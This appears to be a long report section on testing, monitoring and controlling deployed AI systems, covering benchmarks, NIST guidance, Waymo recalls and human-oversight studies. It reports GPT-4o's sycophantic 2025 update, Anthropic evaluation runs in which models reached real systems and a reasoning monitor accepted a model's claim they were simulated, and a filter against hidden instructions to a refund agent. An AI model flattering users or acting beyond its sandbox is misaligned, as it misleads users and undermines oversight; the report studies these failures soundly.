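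Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants, using another language model to play the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and their results predicted human performance poorly, so a developer who relied on them would have missed much of the problem.

The trial has limits. Its participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and someone in pain might describe it more fully or panic. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions before they answer, and a new trial could find a real benefit. But testing a model would still differ from testing people who use it, and a developer could not measure that difference by running the medical cases on the model alone again.

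Testing the models alone was still useful. Even with every relevant fact, they chose the right kind of care only 56.3% of the time, which was a good reason for caution before anyone recruited participants.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A test has "construct validity" if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Arithmetic word problems may be meant to test reasoning, but a model can fail one because it misinterprets the story, or pass because it has memorized a similar problem.

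In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), another Oxford-led team (Bean, Kearns and colleagues) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were designed to measure something like "reasoning" or "safety" without an agreed definition of it. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. The review examined how researchers design benchmarks, so it does not show how closely any score matches performance in use.

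When these statistics are missing, a buyer might pay more for a model that scored higher only by luck. Suppose one model gets 82% on 200 questions and another gets 86%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, so two equally good models would differ by at least 4 points in roughly one comparison in four.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions they might have come from. Reporting a single score conflates the two. Using 22 models and three common benchmarks, NIST found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

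The statistical model that NIST recommends can also distinguish mistakes an AI model tends to repeat from mistakes it makes only some of the time. On two sets of problems, one about reading tables and one about formal logic, the AI models averaged roughly 83%. On the tables, a model's answers to the same question were more consistent, and the differences between questions were larger. On the logic problems, it was more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. An organisation could catch some of these inconsistent mistakes by asking twice and comparing the answers. That would help less with mistakes the model tends to repeat.

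Generalised accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. If claimants ask the benefits chatbot about things nobody thought to test, better statistics will not show how well it answers.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can stop being useful. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model writes code to fix each problem, and automated tests check the code. OpenAI helped select the problems in 2024, human programmers checked them, and developers reported scores on the benchmark with almost every new model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) records that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had been in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

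These faults inflate the score of a model that remembers a solution and may lower the score of a model that finds a new and correct one. The two effects don't reliably cancel out, so adding or subtracting a few points wouldn't correct the total. The faults also mattered more as models improved. When models solved only a third of the problems, a few dozen bad tests made little difference to the ranking. Once models solved most of the problems, many of those still unsolved had bad tests.

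### NIST's guidance on testing

NIST has responded with several documents, each on a different part of the problem. The most general is the planned standard on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which would treat testing as only one method of evaluation, alongside others such as interviews with users. Validation, unlike verification, would require knowledge of the particular use, which developers often lack.

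The standard will not specify which tests to run, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast for that. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed only a draft outline of the standard. It has yet to write the full draft, revise it after comments and submit it to a standards body, whose members may change it again.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST says benchmarks are useful when time, expertise or money is short, but cannot meet every objective. A small benefits office that can't afford a trial with claimants could at least use the draft to ask a supplier what its benchmark score is supposed to measure.

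NIST has set up a platform that keeps its test data secret, so that models are not tested on questions they have already seen. Developers submit models, and organisations with data of their own can submit a dataset and a task. The platform launched in July with results from a single model and three tests, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026). NIST warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

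Outsiders could find the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified by inspecting its problems, but they can't check secret data. NIST will have to find such faults itself or let independent reviewers inspect the data under an agreement not to publish it.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing a test of an organisation's own use of AI, based on its objectives. The test consists of "events", as in an athletics competition, that produce data on what the organisation wants to know. For the hospital's notes tool, one event might be the doctors' comparison of summaries and another might be the nurses' trial with planted mistakes.

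NIST's most recent draft comes closest to the question tested in the Oxford trial. It covers how to measure "uplift", the difference between what people achieve with AI and what they achieve without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft to public comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. Such measurements can quickly become outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed a 2025 trial in which AI had not helped beginners with laboratory work. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, but that models' advice on such work had since become more accurate.

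### Testing in the field

Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to also study AI where people use it. They would begin by asking the people affected what the system is supposed to change and what would probably happen without it. Testers would then try to make the system fail (red-teaming) and use field tests to find out how often the same failures occur in ordinary use. Schwartz and colleagues point out that benchmarks can inform a minimum score but rarely define what would be adequate for a given purpose, so people in the field would have to help decide that.

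NIST has tried a version of this in its ARIA programme, which began with language models. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes the programme's three layers as model testing, red-teaming, and field tests with human users in realistic scenarios.

For common outcomes, critics often exaggerate the usual objections to field tests, which are that they are slow and expensive and that the supplier may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot raises the share of claimants who understand their position from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, it needs about 350 claimants in each group. The chatbot holds about 550 conversations a day, so the office could find enough people within a week, although it would have to pay someone to interview them.

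The objection is much stronger for rare harms. The chatbot gives a wrong deadline in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. The office would need about 94,000 conversations in each group, or nearly a year's traffic, to have the same chance of detecting that a new version halves this rate. By then the chatbot would have given dozens of people the wrong date. Moving a test into the field makes it more representative, but the rule of three still applies.

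Other kinds of evidence are most useful here. The hospital used ordinary software to copy the list of medicines, so its test on 1,000 records only had to confirm that the copying worked. That is easier to test, because simple software tends to make the same mistake every time.

### What would settle the disagreement

The dispute is partly about facts that nobody has collected. To collect them, researchers would need many AI systems whose owners wrote down before release how well each would perform in use, and whose performance someone independent measured afterwards. The Epic model provides two such comparisons. The developer's figures were too high for most hospitals the first time and about right the second. Because these comparisons cover only two versions of one product, they can't show which result is more typical.

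With 50 or 100 products, researchers could check the owners' predictions as they would a forecaster's. If owners gave ranges that they expected to be right 95% of the time, good tests would deserve to be the main ground for release if about 95% of the results fell inside those ranges, but not if only half did. The data could also show which features of a test matter most. Most of the gap between test results and performance in use might disappear when testers draw cases at random from the place of use, in which case a silent trial would usually be enough, or it might remain until real users take part, as the Oxford trial suggests for advice to the public. The sample would have to include products that their owners withdrew or never released, because a sample of only successes would make testing look better than it is.

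Testing before release probably predicts performance in use better for some kinds of system than for others. Someone testing a program that sorts scanned forms can run it on last month's forms and come very close to the conditions of use, because no one has to interpret the output and a misplaced form is easy to recover. Few tests of a chatbot that gives medical advice come that close. A reasonable owner could release the sorting program on its test results alone, but would want a trial with patients before releasing the chatbot.

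## Does monitoring find failures in time?

A trial with patients would show how a medical chatbot performed during the trial. After release, the supplier will update the model, doctors will revise their advice and people will find new uses for it, so the chatbot's owner needs monitoring to find new failures. Some people also argue that good monitoring can replace long testing before release. Whether it can depends on how quickly somebody notices and stops a failure, and on how many people the failure harms in the meantime.

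### Six steps from a fault to a repair

Monitoring reduces harm only if an organisation completes a chain of six steps. For the benefits office's chatbot, they could be:

1. **Record:** the office saves the chatbot's conversations.
2. **Measure:** a caseworker checks a sample of answers against the rules in force.
3. **Compare:** she compares the number of errors with a threshold that the office set earlier.
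4. **Alert:** if the count reaches the threshold, she tells the manager.
5. **Decide:** the manager judges whether there is a real fault and what to do about it.
6. **Act:** the office corrects the chatbot or switches it off, and contacts the people it misled.

The delays add up. Suppose a fault begins on a Tuesday and raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to 2%. The caseworker draws her sample on Friday and finishes checking it the next Wednesday. The manager discusses it at the following Monday's meeting, and the supplier repairs the fault that Thursday, 16 days after it began. In that time the chatbot gives about 88 more wrong answers than usual, even though everyone does their job and the first sample reveals the fault.

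One missing step can make the others useless. Silicon Valley Bank's stress test completed the first four, but the bank disregarded the result.

### What can change after release

A system's inputs can change, the correct outcome for a given input can change, and people can change how they use the system. Each change needs a different kind of monitoring.

| What changes | Example | What can reveal it |
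|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A data company changes its codes for heart failure | A weekly count of patients with each code |
| Link between inputs and outcomes | The legislature raises the earnings limit | A comparison of answers with the current rules |
| Use | Nurses stop opening the full record and read only the summary | A count of how often nurses open the record |

Changes in inputs are the easiest to detect, because software can compare this week's data with last month's even when the correct answers aren't available. But many such changes are harmless. For example, claimants may ask a benefits chatbot more about heating payments every December, and it may answer them well.

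Input monitoring would also miss the new earnings limit, because claimants ask the same questions as before and the chatbot gives the same answers, which are now wrong. And if nurses stop opening the full record, the notes and summaries may look normal while more mistakes reach patients.

### How many answers to check

If the share of wrong answers doubles from 1% to 2%, a caseworker who checks 100 answers a week should expect two errors instead of one. Chance easily explains that difference, because even if the rate had stayed at 1%, she would find two or more errors in 26% of weeks.

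With 2,000 answers a week, she should expect 40 errors instead of 20. At the normal 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the count is √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 4.45. A count of 40 is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations above normal and would almost never happen by chance.

The office also has to choose a threshold, which is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults:

| Weekly sample | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of an alarm in a week with doubled errors | Average wait for an alarm |
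|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 errors | About 14 a year | 60% | Under 2 weeks |
| 100 | 4 errors | About 1 a year | 14% | 7 weeks |
| 2,000 | 30 errors | About 1 a year | 96% | About 1 week |

A manager who receives 14 false alarms a year may stop taking them seriously. With the higher threshold, the small sample takes seven weeks on average to reveal the fault, and the chatbot gives about 270 extra wrong answers in that time. The large sample reveals the fault much faster, but checking it at three minutes per answer would take 100 hours of work a week.

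The office can make better use of a small sample by choosing which conversations go into it. The chatbot gives a wrong deadline in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, so a random weekly sample of 100 would contain one about every 20 weeks. If one conversation in 20 is about a deadline, the error rate among those is 1 in 100. A caseworker who checks the same number of conversations, but only ones about deadlines, will find wrong deadlines 20 times as fast.

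### Outcomes known only months later

The caseworker can look up the right answer the same day, but a lender has to wait. Suppose a bank judges its scoring program by the share of borrowers who default within 12 months, and the program becomes unreliable in January. The full results for January's loans arrive the following January. By then, at 500 loans a month, the bank has made 6,000 loans with the faulty program.

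The bank could watch for missed payments in the first two months instead. That signal would come sooner but be less reliable, since some borrowers miss a payment and then recover, while others pay on time until their business collapses. The bank would also learn nothing about the businesses that the program wrongly refused.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked people who monitor AI systems what makes the work difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report on three workshops held in April and May 2025, and on a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted what people had said and written into six categories of monitoring, which the benefits chatbot can illustrate:

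| Category | What it measures | For the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of deadlines that are correct |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | How often the chatbot is unavailable |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether claimants understand the answers |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Attempts to extract other claimants' data |
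| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether the office deletes records on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether fewer eligible people claim benefits |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way people change their behaviour as they get used to a system.

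Many of the problems concerned methods. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring, and asked how to set a baseline and how far performance should fall before someone acts. They often had no reliable set of correct answers to compare with a system's output. The papers confirmed that true outcomes are often late, expensive or unavailable. Asking users is an imperfect substitute because most ignore pop-up surveys and those who respond tend to be unhappy.

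Access to data was another difficulty, since no single company sees the whole system. A developer may not know what its model is used for unless its customers say, and the customers can't inspect the model. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. In one experiment that Rao and colleagues cite, several teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the team without it failed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can't monitor all the copies or recall them.

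Participants also thought that companies had weak incentives to look for failures. Monitoring costs money, customers may not pay extra for it, and a company that reports an incident may expose itself to lawsuits or help its competitors. It was also unclear who was responsible for monitoring. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" If the benefits office discovers a fault in the supplier's model, it can switch off the chatbot but can't repair the model.

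The researchers counted statements, not failures, so the study shows what practitioners find hard but not how often monitoring fails or how long it takes. The answers may also depend on who attended. In the largest workshop, where participants could choose more than one role, about 84 of the 157 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as people who deploy or distribute AI systems.

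### Incident management

Once monitoring reveals a problem, someone has to decide on a response and carry it out. NIST held a workshop on this in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST says the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

A security breach and a model fault call for different responses. If an attacker breaks into the benefits office's server, the security team can disconnect it and restore a clean copy. If the chatbot gives wrong deadlines because of a fault in the model, there may be no clean copy to restore, and the office has to find the claimants who relied on those deadlines. It also needs the original conversations, because the chatbot may give a different answer if asked again.

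NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as areas for further work. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority. A company that exchanges safety information well could still report incidents badly, or the reverse.

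The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, reached similar conclusions from a conference in Athens on AI incidents. It found that organisations detect incidents too late and that their capacity to respond exists only on paper. Like NIST's findings, these come from discussions rather than measurements, but both groups agree that the steps after measuring need at least as much work as the measuring.

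### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. In one example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

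OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

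OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could do this quickly because it ran the model itself and still had the old version. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update (reproduced by Longterm Wiki), so a fault that lasts a few days can reach a great many people.

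The A/B test was a poor way to detect flattery because flattery can raise users' ratings. A larger sample would have measured users' approval more precisely and might have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

### Waymo's record and its freeway closures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in US cities. According to company figures in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

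Waymo made this comparison itself, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, cautions that the result depends on the method. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favoured Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Two favourable results from different analysts are still good evidence that the cars have fewer crashes overall.

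Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. A company safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo improved how its cars handled closures.

On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. These dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo began installing new software on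 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

Waymo's cars had more incidents in construction zones after the repair, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and that one had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo says that there were no injuries or collisions, but it then paused freeway driving nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas.

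The injury record and the freeway ban are compatible. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a freeway closure and that an injury crash is 100 times as likely there (both figures are invented). Closures would then account for about two of Waymo's 185 crashes, too few to detect from the total, which would typically vary by about 14 either way by chance alone. Waymo found the hazard because it reviewed individual events in which a car did something dangerous, whether or not the car hit anything.

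Waymo's other recalls show why a company has to keep monitoring after a repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car sometimes stopped for a school bus, calculated that it might be in the bus's way and drove on while the bus was still stopped. A feature designed to keep the cars from obstructing buses caused the error. In April 2026 an empty car encountered a flooded road that it could not cross, and Waymo changed its operations the same day. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that several more cars were caught in floodwater in Atlanta the next month and that Waymo paused service there.

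### Can monitoring replace long testing?

One argument for releasing early is that testing can't find every failure. By the rule of three, a developer would need millions of clean tests to rule out a very rare failure, and some failures appear only when the public uses the system. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o update that real-world use helps it spot problems that its tests miss. Delay can also cause harm. If Waymo's estimate is right and its rides replaced journeys with human drivers, keeping its cars off the road until they had covered 271 million test miles would have led to hundreds of additional injury crashes.

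Critics reply that the first people harmed then serve as the test. SFist (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Bay Area passenger wrote that his Waymo had driven through cones at freeway speed while police followed, and that he had "felt utterly helpless". Unlike the passenger, who had at least chosen to ride in the car, workers in a closed lane have not agreed to take part in the test.

Releasing a system to a few people first reduces the harm, but only up to a point. Suppose a fault in the bank's refund agent harms 1 customer in 1,000, and every harmed customer complains at once. Suppose also that the bank needs 20 complaints to recognise the fault and then two days to switch the agent off.

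| Release | Customers harmed before the bank recognises the fault | Harmed while it decides and acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 claims a day | 20, in about 10 hours | 100 | 120 |
| 1% of claims | 20, in 40 days | 1 | 21 |

The small release nearly eliminates the harm from slow decisions, but it doesn't protect the first 20 customers, because the bank learns of the fault only through them. That may be acceptable for an $80 refund if the bank pays everyone back. It would not be acceptable for a tool that recommends doses of medicine, unless the hospital first ran a silent trial.

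Both companies could also have looked for these particular faults before release. OpenAI's researchers were already working on related behaviour, its testers had given a warning, and a sycophancy test would have taken little extra work. Construction zones are a familiar part of freeway driving, and Waymo could have staged one on a closed road. The right test is easier to identify after a failure, and neither company could have tested for everything. But a developer who expects monitoring to find faults has less reason to look for the obvious ones before release.

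Monitoring can replace much of the testing when failures are common, quickly visible and easy to reverse, as when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. The argument for replacing tests is weak when a single failure can kill someone or when outcomes take a year to appear. Even in those cases, long testing can't remove the need for monitoring, and the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to both test and monitor them.

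### Measuring the time to detection

People disagree about how far to rely on monitoring partly because few companies publish the dates that would show how well it works. The two cases above are exceptions:

| Event | GPT-4o update | Waymo in construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24–25 April 2025 | November 2025 |
| First known incident | Within days | 11 April 2026 |
| Company reviews or recognises the problem | 27 April | 20 April |
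| First restriction or correction | 27 April | After the April review |
| Repair complete | About 29 April | 29 June, with more incidents by November |

Researchers would need such dates for several hundred faults, along with the number of people harmed by each date and who found each fault. The case for shorter testing would be much stronger if a company's own monitors found most faults after only a few minor injuries or losses. It would be weaker if users and journalists found most of them, or if repairs often failed.

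Some of this information already exists for cars. Recall reports include a chronology, and companies must report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. OpenAI published its chronology voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries for lessons on how the United States could set up incident reporting for AI.

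Judging monitoring by a list of known faults makes it look too good, because the list omits the faults that nobody found. Researchers can estimate how many are missing by comparing two independent sources. Suppose a company's monitors find 40 faults and users report 30, with 20 on both lists. The monitors found two-thirds of the faults that users reported. If they also found two-thirds of all faults, there were 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different faults, so ten remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because monitors and users are both likely to miss faults that leave no visible trace.

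The comparison also requires an estimate of what longer testing would have found. Researchers could give the original version of a faulty system to testers who don't know about the fault, and record how long they take to find it. If most testers found it within a month, another month of testing could have prevented the harm. If hardly any did, early release and close monitoring may have been the quickest way to find it.

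## Do controls work, and is human oversight one of them?

Testing and monitoring can reveal a fault, but an organisation also needs controls to keep the fault from hurting anyone. A control can remove a hazard, prevent harm, detect it or limit it. The bank's refund agent could have one of each:

| What the control does | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a hazard | Narrower permissions: the agent can send money only to the card that made the payment | An update restores the wider permissions |
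| Prevents harm | A filter blocks claims that contain hidden instructions to the agent | Someone words the instructions in a new way |
| Detects harm | An alert tells the manager when refunds rise unusually fast | The manager has had too many false alarms and ignores it |
| Limits harm | Rollback: the bank restores the agent's previous version and cancels refunds still in the queue | The old version no longer works with the payment system |

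### Why engineers prefer to remove the hazard

A filter has to work every time. If thieves send the bank 10,000 malicious claims a year to divert refunds to new accounts, a filter that stops 99% of them lets 100 through. But if the agent cannot pay new accounts, none of the claims can divert a refund to one, even when the filter is broken and the manager is away.

Kroll and colleagues call such designs "inherently safe" and think AI developers pay them too little attention. Developers more often add filters and guardrails to a model or leave operators and users to watch for problems.

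Removing a hazard usually removes something useful as well. A customer whose card has expired would have to wait for an employee, and a bank that removed every hazard would have no refund agent. The bank therefore needs other controls for the hazards it keeps.

An organisation also has to check that the hazard has gone. Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack by asking them to break into made-up computer systems. In July 2026 it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The tests should have had no internet connection, and the models were told they had none, but a misconfiguration had left one open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had known this. Checking the connections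 beforehand would have helped them find the problem sooner.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it says that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It also blames the models, which tended to disregard signs that the systems were real. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have other controls in case the isolation fails.

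### Controls that fail together

Adding a second control may help less than it seems to. Suppose that the refund agent makes 1,000 faulty payments a year and that a filter and an employee each miss 10% of them.

- If their mistakes are independent: 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 get through (1%)
- If the employee misses half of what the filter lets through: 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 get through (5%)

Testing each control separately would not show which case applies. In the second case, the employee could still miss 10% of all the faults, made up of 50 of the 100 that the filter let through and 50 of the 900 that it stopped. To find out, the bank has to send the same faults past both controls and count how many neither catches.

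Kroll and colleagues consider the "Swiss cheese model" outdated. In this model, each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. They object that it treats failures as random. A single budget cut, for example, could leave the bank with both an outdated filter and an overworked employee.

Controls also tend to fail together when they rely on the same information. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which used the model's written reasoning, would have missed the most worrying one because it accepted the model's claim that the systems were simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour.

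People can also be misled when AI systems agree on a wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when two AIs agreed on the wrong answer.

Combining controls is much more useful when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and machines made different errors. This is a good reason to make a person the second control, but an overseer who sees the AI's answer before forming a view may adopt its errors.

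### The case for human oversight

Human oversight is the most disputed control. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and the OCC's framework suggests several forms of it for banks. Supporters give three main reasons.

One reason for human oversight is accountability. A customer who has wrongly lost $900 needs to reach somebody who can explain the decision and reverse it, and the bank can't discipline a model. Another is local knowledge. If a furniture shop closes suddenly, the agent may treat 50 similar claims as fraud, while an employee who lives nearby knows they are genuine. The third is the power to stop the system. The hospital's senior nurse switched off the ranking tool when too many patients came back as emergencies, without needing to know about the heart failure codes.

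Some evidence from real work suggests that people notice a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program gives staff a risk score for each report of child neglect or abuse. When a technical fault made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow them than the correct ones.

### Ben Green's case against relying on it

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, regards Allegheny as an exception. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that their presence makes it easier for governments to justify using faulty or controversial algorithms.

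Lack of time is part of the first problem. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Suppose one bank employee must decide 400 large refunds in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. If reading the evidence takes four minutes, she can read 120 files and has to trust the agent on the other 280. Even if she catches nine in ten of the false claims in the files she reads, she will catch only 27% of all false claims, though the bank can still truthfully say that an employee approves every large refund.

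Green's second objection would apply even if overseers had more time. Officials who would hesitate to let an unreliable program decide benefit claims may accept it once a caseworker has the final say, even though the program has not improved. If something goes wrong, they can blame the caseworker. It is also hard to prove that a machine misled an overseer. For example, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that when an AI tool helps choose job applicants, people may disagree about what the fair decision would have been.

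Green would still allow human oversight but would put the burden of proof on agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and approve the plan.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

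Much depended on who was better to begin with. One team used the same design, and an AI with the same accuracy, for two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to ignore it. Across all the experiments, combining people with AI improved performance when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and worsened it when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them an explanation, made no significant difference.

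These results are dated, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023. If the pattern still holds, human review will become less useful for accuracy as models improve, because fewer reviewers will be more accurate than the model they review.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how people can make a fairly good system worse. The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, and participants could follow or override it. For every 100 trials, the results were:

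| | Followed | Overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 54.2 | 20.8 |
| Wrong advice | 15.3 | 9.7 |

Participants made the right choice in 63.9% of trials, 54.2% by following correct advice and 9.7% by overriding wrong advice. They would have reached 75% by always following the AI. They had some ability to spot errors, since they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But correct advice was three times as common, so their overrides lowered accuracy overall.

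The experiment also compared four ways of presenting the advice. With richer displays, people followed more of the correct advice (77% in one condition, against 68% in another) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35% against 44%). The displays changed how much people trusted the AI without improving their judgement of when to trust it.

Training doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9%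 for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Only half of the altered set contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show that training is useless.

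*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in diagnosis by José Daniel Sánchez (not the Sánchez who tested models on charts), describes two studies of breast X-rays. In one, 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In the other, ten readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. A missing prompt can therefore mislead people too, which matters for the refund agent if employees carefully check only the claims it flags.

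Organisations often ask people to take over when an AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it had answered wrongly, the gain was only five points and could have been due to chance. A bank that sends doubtful claims to employees might get better results if they decide before seeing the agent's answer.

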